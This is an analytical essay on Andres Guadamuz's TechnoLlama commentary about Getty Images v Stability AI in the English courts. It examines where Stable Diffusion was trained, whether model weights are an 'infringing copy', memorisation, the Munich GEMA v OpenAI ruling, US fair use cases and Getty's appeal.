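# Andres Guadamuz's commentary on Getty Images v Stability AI in the UK

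## The lawsuit, the commentator and the law in dispute

*Getty Images v Stability AI* is an English lawsuit about Stable Diffusion, a program that turns written descriptions into pictures. Getty Images, a large supplier of stock photographs, accuses Stability AI, the British company behind the program, of taking millions of its images from the web without a licence and training the program on them. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court ruled largely in Stability's favour on 4 November 2025. Her 200-page judgment made national headlines, which is rare for a judgment of that length on technical points of copyright and trade mark law, as the law firm Wiggin (2025) remarked. Getty has since taken part of its copyright case to the Court of Appeal.

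Andres Guadamuz is a scholar of intellectual property law at the University of Sussex who has followed the case on his blog, TechnoLlama. He also uses image generators, so he knows Stable Diffusion at first hand. Around 6 February 2023, three weeks after Getty sued, he gave it the prompt "Old image of a cinema, Getty Images" and got back a picture with something like Getty's logo on it, which he showed in a post about the case. In the comments, in December 2023, he said he had been prompting for over a year and a half and had never put Getty's name in a prompt except for research. He is not a neutral reporter, though. After the judgment, he called it "a fantastic decision" on TechnoLlama and complained that its critics had plainly not read it.

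### Getty Images and Stability AI

Getty began in 1995 and grew by mergers and acquisitions, as Smith recounts in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025). It licenses photographs, video and illustrations to newspapers, advertising agencies, banks and other customers in more than 200 countries, and its websites hold hundreds of millions of items. Every picture on those sites carries a watermark, a grey translucent banner with the name Getty Images or iStock (Getty's second brand), and customers must pay for a licence to get a clean version. Every picture also has a caption, sometimes long and detailed. Getty argues that this makes its library especially desirable for machine learning. It acted on that view in 2023 by launching its own image generator, developed with the chipmaker Nvidia and trained on its licensed stock.

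Getty does not own all the pictures it sells. It estimates that more than 50,000 photographers and other contributors own copyright in work they license to it exclusively. Five companies in the Getty group brought the claim with a sixth claimant, the trading company of Thomas Barwick, an American photographer with about 35,000 still images on Getty's sites. The court could not have tried the ownership of millions of pictures one at a time, so the parties agreed to argue over small samples. Stability agreed not to dispute that it had used 17 of the sample works in training.

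Emad Mostaque founded Stability in November 2019. Researchers at universities in Munich and Heidelberg, among them Björn Ommer and Robin Rombach, developed the method behind Stable Diffusion with Patrick Esser of Runway, and the paper appeared in December 2021. Stability's contribution to the first version was computing power. It let Rombach and a colleague use a large cluster of machines, all outside the UK, that it rented from Amazon. Version 1 came out on 22 August 2022, and Rombach joined Stability that autumn. The company released version 2.0, trained from scratch, in November 2022 and a higher-resolution line, SD XL, from April 2023.

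People in the UK could download the program and run it on their own computers, or they could send prompts to Stability's machines abroad through a website called DreamStudio or a programming interface for developers. Much of the legal argument depends on the difference between downloading the program, which brings a file into the country, and using DreamStudio, which gives the user only pictures. By October 2022 Mostaque claimed more than 1.5 million DreamStudio users, while the company counted over 200,000 downloads.

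### How Stable Diffusion learned from captioned pictures

Stable Diffusion's trainers started from LAION-5B, a dataset that pairs 5.85 billion image links with captions but contains no pictures. LAION, a non-profit organisation in Hamburg, built it by searching a public archive of the web for images with "alt text", the hidden caption that a web page can attach to a picture. The trainers used filtered portions of the dataset, which together came to about 3 billion pairs.

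By Stability's account, the trainers next downloaded each image from its web address, stored a copy on Amazon's servers and then made temporary copies in the memory of the graphics chips used for training. This is the stage that most plainly involves copying photographs.

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, "latent" because it works on a compressed version of each picture instead of the full grid of pixels. During training, the software compresses a picture, adds random noise to the result and feeds it to a neural network along with the caption. The network estimates the added noise. The software compares this estimate with the true noise and slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called the model weights, to improve the next estimate. The weights start out random, and after an enormous number of adjustments they encode a great deal about how pictures look and how words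 relate to them.

Training produces a file of weights, which takes up 3.44 gigabytes for versions 1.1 to 1.4, according to expert evidence that Guadamuz quotes on TechnoLlama. To make a new picture, the program starts from random noise and removes it bit by bit, guided by the user's prompt at each step. It doesn't need the training pictures for this, and Smith found that the model does not store them.

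A network trained this way can learn to draw a watermark that recurs across a great many training pictures, just as it can learn the shape of a window. Guadamuz explained his cinema picture by saying that the model had in effect memorised Getty's logo and could place it on request, although the scene underneath did not seem to come from any Getty photograph.

The parties still dispute how many Getty pictures were used in the training. According to CMS's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2026), Getty's figures are 12 million photographs, videos and illustrations for the first version, including 7.3 million copyright works, and 7.5 million for the second, including 4.4 million copyright works. Stability conceded only that it had used "at least some" images from Getty's sites.

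### What Getty claimed

Getty made six claims, and they attach to different moments in the life of the model.

Two of the claims are about copying. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 (CDPA), only the copyright owner may do certain things with a work, including copying all or a substantial part of it. Anyone else who does one of these things without permission commits primary infringement, which Guadamuz calls direct infringement. Getty alleged that Stability copied its photographs when it downloaded them for training, and again when some generated images reproduced substantial parts of them. It later extended the second claim to a feature that lets users upload a picture and get a variation on it. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2023), Smith quotes Getty's allegation that users could use this feature to make "essentially identical copies of copyright works".

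UK copyright covers only acts done in the UK, a rule called territoriality. If Stability trained its model abroad, the training claim fails, however many pictures Stability copied.

The third claim, secondary infringement, offers a way round that obstacle. Under sections 22 and 23 of the CDPA, a person infringes by importing an "infringing copy" into the UK, possessing one in the course of business, or selling or distributing one, if they know or have reason to believe that it is an infringing copy. The barrister Lambert (2023) notes in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* that the earlier cases concerned things like shoes, compact discs and football sticker albums. Section 27 defines an infringing copy as an article whose making infringed copyright or, if the article was imported, would have infringed copyright had it taken place in the UK. Someone who imports pirate discs can therefore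 be liable even though UK copyright does not reach the overseas factory that pressed them. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion is such an import because making its weights in the UK would have been an infringement, and that this is enough without any claim that the weights contain its photographs.

Guadamuz uses this term loosely in the opening summary of his post on the judgment, where he applies "secondary infringement" to the allegation that Stability authorised its users to generate copies. Authorising someone else's copying falls under section 16 of the CDPA, as copying itself does, so it is primary infringement and not the claim that Smith decided under sections 22 and 23. Later in the post he correctly describes that claim as one about the model itself, but a reader who stops at the summary will misunderstand what the court ruled on.

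The fourth claim concerned database right, which is separate from copyright. It protects the investment in assembling a collection, whoever owns the individual items. Extracting a substantial part of the contents without consent infringes the right. Getty claimed that its collection of pictures, captions and other data was a protected database and that scraping it amounted to extraction.

The last two claims, trade mark infringement and passing off, were about Getty's name. Getty has registered GETTY IMAGES and ISTOCK as UK trade marks, and it alleged that Stable Diffusion put them on synthetic pictures as watermarks. Getty pleaded all three kinds of infringement in section 10 of the Trade Marks Act 1994. The first is the use of an identical sign for identical goods or services. The second is the use of an identical or similar sign in a way likely to confuse the public. The third is the use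 of a sign in a way that takes unfair advantage of a mark's reputation or harms it. Passing off, the sixth claim, is an older wrong that comes from case law rather than statute. A trader commits it by misrepresenting its goods or services as someone else's and so damaging the other's goodwill.

Getty dropped the training, output and database claims towards the end of the trial. Smith dismissed the secondary infringement claim and upheld a small part of the trade mark claim. She left the passing off claim undecided at the parties' invitation.

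### The course of the case, and when Guadamuz wrote about it

Smith's judgments supply most of the dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 January 2023 | Getty issues its claim in the High Court |
| May 2023 | Getty serves its particulars of claim |
| 28 July 2023 | Stability asks the court to throw out much of the case before trial |
| 1 December 2023 | Smith refuses, and the case goes on towards trial |
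| 22 April 2024 | The court orders a first trial on liability alone |
| 9–30 June 2025 | The trial takes place, over twelve days of hearings |
| 4 November 2025 | Smith gives judgment |
| 16 December 2025 | Smith gives Getty permission to appeal on secondary infringement |
| Week of 9 November 2026 | The Court of Appeal hears Getty's appeal |

Guadamuz writes on TechnoLlama that Getty sued in May 2023, four months later than the date in the table. Smith's date for the start of the suit is correct, and Bloomberg Law's *AI Art Faces Suits as Photo Owners Fight Online Free-for-All* (2023) reported the filing that same week. Guadamuz seems to have dated the suit from Getty's particulars of claim, which were served on 12 May 2023, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Generative AI in the courts*. An English claimant can start a case with a short claim form and set out the detailed allegations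 later, in the particulars.

After the trial judgment, Smith (2025), in the December ruling in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, gave Getty permission to appeal because the meaning of "infringing copy" for an AI model was a new point of law on which reasonable lawyers might differ. She refused Stability permission to appeal against the trade mark findings. The Court of Appeal therefore had a narrow question before it, a limit discussed in Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. No appeal ruling had surfaced by early December 2026. Getty is also suing in the United States, where it alleges that the training took place. Mills & Reeve report that it dropped its first US action, in Delaware, and filed again in the Northern District of California.

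Guadamuz's commentary consists of two posts on the case and one on a related German case. Guadamuz (2023), *High Court rules that Getty v Stability AI case can proceed*, appeared on 5 December 2023, four days after the ruling it discusses. Guadamuz (2025), *Getty Images v Stability AI*, appeared on 6 November 2025, two days after the trial judgment. Guadamuz (2025), *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, appeared on 22 November 2025 and covers a Munich court's decision against the maker of ChatGPT and in favour of GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and songwriters. Guadamuz links that decision to the Getty judgment in his first lines. The link is apt because the Munich court found infringement in the model itself, which Getty had failed to establish in London.

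These are a specialist's quick reactions, and they have the faults of hasty writing. The day after the first post appeared, a commenter pointed out that Getty's trade mark and passing off claims were still part of the case. Guadamuz replied that he had misread the ruling and would correct the text. The blog's index also gives that post a second date, 6 November 2025, which is apparently when it was last edited. He published his piece on the judgment that same day, so the current text of the 2023 post may not be exactly what he wrote before he knew the result.

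A search of Guadamuz's blog, TechnoLlama, found no posts on the case from January 2023, when Getty sued, from June or July 2025, when the case went to trial and Getty dropped its main claim, or from 2026, the year of the appeal. He may well have commented elsewhere, in papers or to journalists. He did write on the blog about other AI copyright disputes. In 2023 he covered a photographer's suit against LAION and novelists suing OpenAI, and by November 2026 his post on *Like Company v Google*, a European case, was among the blog's most popular. With no post found from the summer of 2025, his explanation of why Getty dropped the training claim dates from November 2025, when he already had Smith's account of it.

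## Where Stable Diffusion was trained and why Getty dropped its main claim

Getty's main claim, that its photographs were copied for training, could succeed only if at least some of the copying happened in the UK. Smith called the question of where it happened the Location Issue. Stability tried and failed to win on this issue in 2023, but Getty conceded it near the end of the trial in June 2025. Guadamuz saw early that location could decide the claim, but some details in his account are wrong, and the lesson he drew for UK copyright policy has a serious gap.

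### Stability's attempt to end the claim early

In July 2023, before filing a defence, Stability applied for reverse summary judgment, in which a defendant asks the court to reject a claim without a trial because it has no real prospect of success. A "real" prospect means a realistic rather than fanciful one, so the claimant need not show that it will probably win. The judge must not conduct a "mini-trial" on the papers, and must allow for evidence that may emerge later, especially through disclosure, when each side hands over relevant documents. CMS's *High Court dismisses summary judgment application in Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that the test is hard for a defendant to meet.

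Getty's case that the training took place in the UK was weak. The law firm Reed Smith pointed out that only one paragraph of Getty's particulars of claim connected the training with the UK, and that Getty was relying there on an inference that some of the downloading must have happened on computers in the UK because many of Stability's developers lived and worked there.

In response, Mostaque said that Stability secured a cluster of Amazon machines in American data centres in November 2021 and used it for all its work on Stable Diffusion. He also said that nobody who had worked on the training for Stability had been based in the UK. Another Stability witness, Mr O'Donoghue, reviewed the company's Amazon account. Amazon's customers choose the region where their work runs, and he found that Stability had bought processing for the training only in American regions. The company's Notting Hill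 office had ordinary laptops and no racks of graphics chips.

Smith thought this evidence would, on its face, give "strong support" to a finding at trial that no training or development had taken place in the UK. But she also found many problems with it, some created by Mostaque's own public statements. In an interview posted in August 2022, he answered a question about the model's bad outputs by mentioning programmers from Russia and Ukraine whose UK residency the company had "fast tracked". On a podcast that December, he again spoke of bringing Ukrainian developers to the UK. In January 2023, he said that work had "kicked off" about 14 months earlier, which would be late 2021. According to his witness statement, however, nobody at Stability was working on image models that year.

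None of this proved that anyone had trained Stable Diffusion in London. The programmers might have been working on another product, as Stability's barrister suggested. But when Mostaque filed a second statement shortly before the hearing, he did not address the remarks about the programmers.

There were other gaps in the evidence about where the model was trained. Mostaque had asked his personnel department whether any UK employee had worked on the model, but he did not tell the court what answers he received. Amazon's bills listed data transfers involving its London region. O'Donoghue was "confident" that these were unconnected with the training, but he had not established what they were, and Getty's expert, Professor Farid, said that they could cover a large number of images. A confidential plan for moving Stability's work to Amazon suggested that the company had earlier used other computers,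 and no witness explained where those were. The timing also looked odd, because Farid would have expected at least nine months of development before the final stage of training, while Mostaque said the work started in late May 2022 and finished with the release in August.

Smith also refused to treat development as just another word for training. A team might train the model in America but copy photographs to a laptop in London to test it, and that copying could itself infringe UK copyright. On the evidence she had, she thought it more than fanciful that local machines in the UK had been used, so she sent the claim to trial.

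### What Guadamuz made of the ruling

Guadamuz wrote on TechnoLlama that an application to strike out Getty's claims was "never going to succeed". A few paragraphs later, he wrote that the location evidence "could have been enough on its own" to end the case in the UK. These views are hard to reconcile, because if the evidence was nearly enough, the application had a decent chance. His summary of the ruling, "Almost, but not quite over the line", fits the second view, which is closer to what Smith wrote.

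Part of the problem is that Guadamuz treats striking out a claim and summary judgment as one procedure. When a court considers striking out a claim, it assumes that the claimant's alleged facts are true, so Amazon's bills would have been irrelevant. Stability wanted Smith to look at the evidence on the training claim, so it needed summary judgment, which was all it sought on that claim.

He also overstated what was at stake when he wrote, in a later edit to the post, that the case "could have finished right there and then" but for Stability's statements on social media. A win on location would have removed only the biggest claim. As CMS note, Stability had not asked for summary judgment on Getty's claim that generated pictures reproduced its photographs, and it dropped its challenge to the trade mark and passing off claims at the hearing. Questions about location would also have remained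 without Mostaque's interviews and the tweets, because Smith expected further evidence on matters including the London transfers, the move to Amazon and the work of each member of Stability's UK development team.

Guadamuz had a stronger case when he corrected press releases that said the judge disbelieved Stability. Smith made no such finding, and she accepted that disclosure might show Mostaque's evidence to be "unimpeachable". But his correction makes the ruling sound milder than it was. He mentions inconsistencies and unanswered questions, but not that Smith saw "obvious question-marks over the credibility of Mr Mostaque's evidence". In its public response, reported in The Global Legal Post's *High Court allows Getty Images’ IP dispute with Stability AI*, Stability said flatly that "Stable Diffusion was not trained in the UK".

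### Jurisdiction and territoriality

Guadamuz wrote in the same post that if all the training took place abroad, the English court "could rule that it has no jurisdiction over the matter". *Getty Images UK claims against Stability AI to proceed to full trial* (Headdon and Hulstein, 2024) also describes the question as one of jurisdiction, and The Fashion Law reported that Stability argued the UK was not "the proper forum".

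Jurisdiction is the wrong word for the Location Issue, however, which was about whether Stability had done anything in the UK that UK copyright forbids. A court has jurisdiction when it has the power to hear a case against a particular defendant, and the High Court plainly had that power because Stability is an English company. If Stability had done nothing in the UK that UK copyright forbids, Getty would lose the training claim on its merits.

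The distinction matters in practice because an English court can sometimes apply foreign copyright law. In *Lucasfilm v Ainsworth* (2011), the makers of *Star Wars* sued an English prop designer who was selling replicas of the films' stormtrooper helmets, some of them to American customers. The UK Supreme Court held that the helmets were not sculptures, so the UK copyright claim failed. It also held that an English court could hear a claim for infringement of American copyright if it had personal jurisdiction over the defendant, as it did here because the designer lived in England.

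On that reasoning, Getty could in principle have asked the High Court to apply American law to copying on Amazon's American machines. A judge might have declined to hear such a claim because an American court was better placed to do so. Getty never made the claim, since it based its English training claim on the UK statute, and it was already suing Stability in the United States. By November 2025 Guadamuz was correctly explaining the problem as one of national rights that don't apply abroad.

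### How Getty gave up the claim

When the trial began on 9 June 2025, the parties' list of 57 issues still included where the training had happened. A London IT specialist testifying for Stability accepted under cross-examination by Getty's barristers that his search for laptops available to the company in the UK was flawed. Smith thought that one of Stability's research scientists was not "a candid witness".

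In 2023, doubts about Stability's account had been enough to let the claim go to trial. But at trial Getty had to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that copying had taken place in the UK. A badly conducted search for laptops did not prove that anybody had used one to train a model.

Shortly before closing submissions, Getty abandoned three claims. It dropped the training claim after acknowledging that there was no evidence Stable Diffusion was trained or developed in the UK. It dropped the claim about outputs because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the allegedly infringing examples, so Getty already had most of what it could have won. It also dropped the database claim, which depended on the other two.

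Getty dropped its training claim because it had failed to find the proof it needed. But it dropped its outputs claim without conceding anything about whether the pictures infringed its copyright, and Smith did not decide the point. She did not decide where the training took place either. Stability had not asked for a formal declaration, so she only recorded that Getty now accepted the training had happened outside the UK.

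In his November 2025 post on TechnoLlama, Guadamuz is inconsistent about when Getty gave up its training claim. He writes in one paragraph that Getty had accepted "by the time of trial" that the training took place abroad, and in the next section that it dropped its claims "during trial". The second version is right. Lewis Silkin's *A mark of progress* (2025) also reports that Getty abandoned the training claim after the parties had tested the evidence in court. Guadamuz makes a bigger mistake when he writes that Getty decided "not to even try to contend this question in the trial", because Getty contended it for most of the trial. His account makes the outcome look inevitable, but it took two and a half years of litigation to settle where Stability had trained the model.

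### The irony argument

Guadamuz thinks the collapse of the claim shows that strict copyright law has left British copyright owners worse off.

1. The UK has no general defence like American fair use, and its exception for text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of large collections, does not cover commercial work.
2. A company that trains a commercial model in the UK on unlicensed material therefore risks infringing copyright, so developers train abroad.
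3. UK copyright does not apply to copying done abroad.
4. Owners in the UK therefore cannot sue under UK law for the copying involved in training, although on paper their protection is stronger.
5. More generous exceptions would bring training to the UK and so within reach of UK lawsuits.

The first step is right. Section 29A of the CDPA, in force since 2014, lets someone with lawful access to a work copy it for computational analysis, but only for non-commercial research. The third step is the ordinary rule of territoriality.

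The second step is weaker because Guadamuz offers no evidence that "no AI developer is conducting any training in the UK at the moment". Taken literally, the claim is false. University researchers train models in the UK, some of them on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, and a company that owns or licenses its training data can train there without relying on a copyright exception. He presumably means large commercial models trained on material scraped from the web, which makes the claim more plausible but still unproven.

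Even if Guadamuz is right about where developers train, copyright may not be the reason. Stable Diffusion is a poor example of a developer training abroad to avoid UK law. According to Mostaque, Stability rented the American machines to offer computing power to researchers, and Rombach and his colleague used them from outside the UK. The witnesses in the 2023 ruling did not mention choosing American data centres to avoid UK copyright. Cheap power, available chips and the location of staff could also explain where developers train. The legal incentive is still real, because a developer renting computing power can choose the country in which it copies much as it chooses any other option.

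The argument fails at its fifth step. An exception attracts developers by making their copying lawful. If the UK allowed commercial training on any work that a developer could lawfully access, training might well move to the UK. An owner could then conveniently sue the developer in an English court, but would lose because of the exception.

Part of the argument would hold under a narrower exception. EU law allows commercial text and data mining unless the copyright owner has expressly reserved its rights. Under a similar UK rule, Getty could reserve its rights and sue a developer that ignored the reservation. Owners could also sue developers who used pirated copies or otherwise broke the exception's conditions, as some who came to the UK for the exception no doubt would. But a developer that wanted to use Getty's pictures without paying would still have reason to train elsewhere, so the exception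 would mostly bring to the UK training that owners had no legal grounds to challenge.

Another way to deal with offshore training is to hold a company liable for what it does with the finished model in the UK. Getty tried this with its surviving claim over importing the model. Smith rejected that claim, and Getty has appealed. Guadamuz's conclusion that British owners have no copyright remedy against training abroad depends on that rejection.

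### Whether American courts would help

If British copyright owners cannot use UK copyright law against training abroad, they can sue under the law of the country where the training happened. Stable Diffusion was trained in the United States, where the fair use defence allows some unlicensed copying. Courts decide whether the defence applies by weighing factors such as the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the original.

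Guadamuz thought in November 2025 that owners would struggle in the US too. He wrote that the law was "far from settled", but that the prevailing position was that courts would treat training as fair use because it was "exceedingly transformative", unless the developer had used shadow libraries (pirate collections of books and papers). The phrase "exceedingly transformative" comes from Judge William Alsup's June 2025 ruling on Anthropic's use of books. Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same Californian court found for Meta in a similar case, but warned that unlicensed training would often be unlawful because generated works could flood the market for the originals. Guadamuz's summary was fair about who had been winning, but less so about how firmly the judges agreed.

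It also left out a case with the opposite outcome. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected a fair use defence from Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had used editorial summaries from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, to train a rival search engine. He stressed that the case did not involve generative AI. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, found that distinction murky and thought the judge had done little to explain it.

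The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026. It was the first decision of its kind from an American appeals court, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters’ Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). In the court's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) describes how contractors wrote about 25,000 memos for Ross, each pairing a legal question with passages from court opinions. They used thousands of Westlaw's summaries, called headnotes, to frame the questions. Ross then trained its software on the memos. The product showed users only passages from existing court opinions, but Ross meant it to compete directly with Westlaw. The court held that copying for such a similar purpose was not fair.

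In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, a lobby group for rights holders, Madigan (2026) argues that the ruling is a bad sign for companies defending generative AI as fair use. The ruling does weaken any general presumption that AI training is fair use, but it does not refute Guadamuz's view of generative models, because Ross's software created no new text. A program that makes new pictures has a better claim to be transformative, though its pictures may also take customers from stock photographers.

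Getty is better placed than most claimants to use the Third Circuit's reasoning because it has its own image generator, much as Thomson Reuters has an AI search tool for Westlaw trained on its headnotes. But the ruling binds only federal courts in that circuit. Getty's American case has moved from Delaware, which is in the circuit, to California, where judges are free to disagree.

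## Whether a trained model is an infringing copy

Getty dropped its training claim because the copying happened abroad. Its remaining copyright argument was that Stability infringed by bringing the finished model into the UK. Smith rejected this because the model had never contained a copy of a Getty photograph. Guadamuz agreed with her, but his main reason, which concerns what models memorise, does not address Getty's argument.

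### What Getty had to prove

To prove secondary infringement under sections 22 and 23 of the CDPA, Getty had to show that the model was an "article", that it was an infringing copy, and that Stability knew or had reason to believe it was an infringing copy. Because the training took place abroad, the court had to ask under section 27 whether Stability would have infringed copyright if it had made the model in the UK.

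Smith recorded that both sides agreed that training had involved storing copies of the photographs, and that repeated exposure to them had shaped the weights. Getty used this hypothetical to argue that the training would have infringed copyright if done in the UK, so the weights were an infringing copy as soon as they existed.

Stability argued that an article must be a physical object, and that a model sent over the internet is not one. It also argued that an infringing copy must be a copy, and that the weights contained none of Getty's pictures. Either argument would have defeated the claim. Smith rejected the first and accepted the second.

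Getty had less trouble on the issue of knowledge, which Smith considered in case a higher court disagreed with her about the law. In June 2022, two months before the first release, Stability staff including Mostaque discussed getting "watermarks out of the dataset" in an internal chat. They also raised the possibility that a "PR/legal fight" would limit them to training on public domain data. In February 2023 an employee emailed colleagues that every model then in development was "not releasable", citing copied logos and artworks among the problems. After the trial, the parties gave Smith an agreed decision tree indicating that Stability admitted knowledge if Getty's reading of the Act was right.

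### Whether a download can be an "article"

The Act does not define "article". Getty pointed out that people speak of news articles and articles of a constitution, neither of which is a physical object. Stability relied on an earlier case in which the judge said that importation happens when goods physically arrive, but that case concerned shoes. Smith thought the word was too general to settle the question by itself, so she looked at what the Act treats as a copy.

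Under section 17, copying a work includes "storing the work in any medium by electronic means". Smith reasoned that if an electronic file can be a copy, it can also be an infringing copy and therefore an article. Storage media in 1988 included floppy disks and magnetic tape, but English courts generally read statutes in light of later technology, under the "always speaking" principle. A rule limited to physical objects would leave authors unprotected against people who store and sell copies electronically.

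Guadamuz also agreed with this part of the ruling, and the result is sensible. But one step in Smith's reasoning is shaky, because she wrote that electronic copies can now sit in an intangible cloud with "no physical instantiation", and cloud storage consists of drives in data centres. Guadamuz praised her grasp of the technology and did not mention this. Smith's practical point is stronger, because a download delivers the same copy as a shipped disc without any object crossing the border.

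Smith therefore treated downloads of the model as imports. She found that version 2 and SD XL had been downloaded many times in the UK, perhaps millions of times. Getty accepted that DreamStudio was different because its users never received the model. Smith held that such a service could not be secondary infringement, whatever "infringing copy" means.

### Whether the weights ever had to contain a copy

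Getty's best point was the wording of section 27, which defines an infringing copy as an article whose "making" infringed copyright. Parliament did not add that the finished article must contain the work. Getty also relied on *Sony v Ball* (2004), a case about chips that let PlayStation consoles run pirated games. While a game was running, the console's memory stored pieces of it for a fraction of a second. Mr Justice Laddie ruled that the memory chip was an infringing copy during that time, and remarked that "retention as a copy is no part of the definition".

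Smith thought the case helped Stability because the memory chip was an infringing copy only while it held part of the game, whereas the weights had never held a photograph. She also relied on a pensions case where the judge had said that a defined expression is "seldom an arbitrary label". The word "copy" therefore still mattered, even though section 27 defines the whole phrase "infringing copy". The relevant "making" was the production of the file of weights, not the copying done earlier in training.

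Her reading keeps the law within reasonable limits. Suppose a historian abroad photocopies articles without permission and uses them to write a book that reproduces none of them. If infringement at any stage were enough, an imported copy of the book would be an infringing copy of every article. Getty could reply that Stability fed the photographs directly into the process that set the model's weights, while the photocopies played no part in printing the book, but section 27 contains no test of how closely the copying must be connected to the making.

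Smith's reasoning about the purpose of the Act is weaker. Getty's barrister, Lindsay Lane, argued that copyright owners need protection against people who infringe abroad and then import "the fruits of those acts". Smith answered that where a model is not an infringing copy, Parliament cannot have intended the definition to cover it, which assumes the point in dispute. She also accepted in a footnote that "making" is harder to apply to an intangible article than to a physical one. Getty has stronger arguments on these two points than on *Sony v Ball*.

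### Guadamuz's argument about memorisation

Guadamuz wrote on TechnoLlama that he completely agreed with Smith about the infringing copy claim. He spent most of his defence of the ruling responding to critics who objected that models memorise their training data. Image generators can reproduce superheroes, film scenes and famous photographs, and these critics took that as proof that the models contain copies.

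Guadamuz accepts that models can memorise works, but says memorisation alone does not infringe copyright. He argues that authors have an exclusive right over reproduction, not memorisation, or else "memorising a poem could land you in court". In his view, a copyright owner has a claim if a model has memorised their picture and can reproduce it as an output. He thinks this is good for Disney but bad for almost everyone else, because a model cannot reproduce most of the works it was trained on.

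The poem is a poor comparison because section 17 treats electronic storage as copying, and a file of weights is an electronic medium while a human brain is not. If the weights encode a photograph so closely that a program can recover it, there is a good argument that they store it, which would be copying even if nobody ever generates the picture. An output would then be evidence of that infringement, and possibly a second infringement.

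Stability blocked the prompts that had produced the pictures in Getty's outputs claim, which was enough for Getty to drop it. On Guadamuz's test, a developer can deal with memorised works in the same way. But if a stored copy infringes by itself, blocking prompts does not help, because the copy stays in the model and everyone who downloads the model gets it.

Guadamuz's argument also overlooks that Getty did not claim the model had memorised its pictures. Getty accepted that the weights were not copies of its works and did not contain any, and Smith found no evidence that the model had memorised any of them. Getty's argument was about how Stability made the weights, and did not depend on whether the model had memorised anything.

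Guadamuz quotes the passage in which Smith records this concession, and calls it "a vital part of the ruling going forward". He takes it to mean that claimants must show that a model memorised their particular work. That is sensible advice for anyone who alleges memorisation, but Smith did not have to decide what such a claimant must prove. Her ruling may even help such a claimant, because on her reading an article is an infringing copy while it contains one, even if only for a fraction of a second. A model that still contains an infringing copy should therefore qualify easily.

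The main answer to Getty's argument is that an infringing copy must be a copy. Guadamuz reports this conclusion in one sentence and does not discuss the wording of section 27 or *Sony v Ball*. His post is therefore more useful for understanding the public debate about the ruling than the legal question the Court of Appeal has to resolve.

### What the size of the file proves

Guadamuz also quotes a comparison by one of the experts, Professor Brox. The LAION-5B dataset takes up about 220 terabytes when downloaded, about 64,000 times the size of the 3.44-gigabyte weights file for versions 1.1 to 1.4.

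The model file is too small to contain all its training pictures. The dataset has 5.85 billion images, averaging about 38,000 bytes each, and the file has room for only about 0.6 bytes per image. The trainers used only part of the dataset, but the English-language portion they started from still holds about 2.3 billion images. That leaves about 1.5 bytes for each, little more than a single letter of text takes up.

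The model could still contain some of the training pictures, because training does not divide the space equally among them. A thousand pictures of average size would take up 38 megabytes, or about 1 per cent of the file. This is only a rough indication, because weights do not hold pictures the way a folder does, but the size of the file does not rule out a small number of copies.

The experts agreed that a network can use most of its weights for general patterns and some to memorise individual images. They presumed that the main cause of memorisation was duplication in the training data. A picture that appears hundreds of times moves the weights in the same direction each time, while one that appears once changes them only slightly, and other pictures may move them in different directions.

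In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested whether Stable Diffusion had memorised pictures from its training data. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures, generated 500 images from each caption and found about a hundred near-copies. Memorisation was rare even among these pictures, where they most expected to find it.

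None of this contradicts Guadamuz, who says only that models do not store all of their training data. But Smith held that Stable Diffusion stores none of Getty's copyright works, which the size comparison cannot prove. That holding depended on Getty's concession and the lack of evidence that the model had memorised any particular picture.

### The Munich court's finding of copies in a model

A week after Smith's judgment, the Munich Regional Court ruled on a claim that did allege memorisation. GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, and nobody disputed that OpenAI had used them in training. GEMA's team switched off ChatGPT's web search so that it could not look up the words, then asked it simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were.

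Guadamuz, writing on TechnoLlama, found ChatGPT's output "decidedly underwhelming". It produced just over 70 words of "Über den Wolken" and 25 consecutive words of "36 Grad". From some other songs it produced as few as 15 words, with invented text mixed in.

The court found this sufficient. The matching passages were too long and complex to be a coincidence, it held, so the model must contain the lyrics. It then held that this was reproduction. In its view, weights are no different in principle from a hard drive, as long as suitable tools can make the work perceptible again.

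Guadamuz accepted that there had been a reproduction, though a minimal one, but objected to the court's use of the term "storage". He also criticised its apparent assumption that models will always memorise. He approved of how it applied the EU's text and data mining exception, which he had long argued covers AI training. The court held that the exception covers the copies a developer needs to assemble and analyse its training data, but not copies that remain in the model through memorisation.

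Guadamuz's position shifts in this post. After the Getty ruling, he argued that outputs matter because reproduction, unlike memorisation, is an exclusive right. Here he adds that an output is "the only evidence of whether memorisation has taken place". This claim about proof fits the Munich ruling well, since the court used ChatGPT's answers as evidence of what was in the model. He also calls the decision "useful" for confirming that a reproduction inside a model can fall within the normal reproduction right. If that is correct, the copy in the model can infringe before anyone enters a prompt.

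Guadamuz describes the question of storage as "a huge point of disagreement" between the two courts. They reached opposite findings, but on different models and very different evidence. GEMA argued that the model contained its songs and produced extracts to prove it. Getty had conceded that the weights contained no copies and had abandoned its claim about outputs. An English judge given GEMA's evidence could find a copy in the weights under section 17 without contradicting Smith. The Munich ruling may not be final, since OpenAI has indicated that it will appeal, according to Mills & Reeve.

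### The appeal

Guadamuz expected Getty to appeal on the basis that Smith had "opened the door" to being wrong. She had made fallback findings in case a higher court disagreed with her, but judges often do this. The novelty of the question was a better reason to expect an appeal, and it helped persuade Smith to give permission. In her High Court ruling on permission, she called the issue "a pure question of law" and allowed Getty to argue all its grounds, though she did not necessarily think each one was strong.

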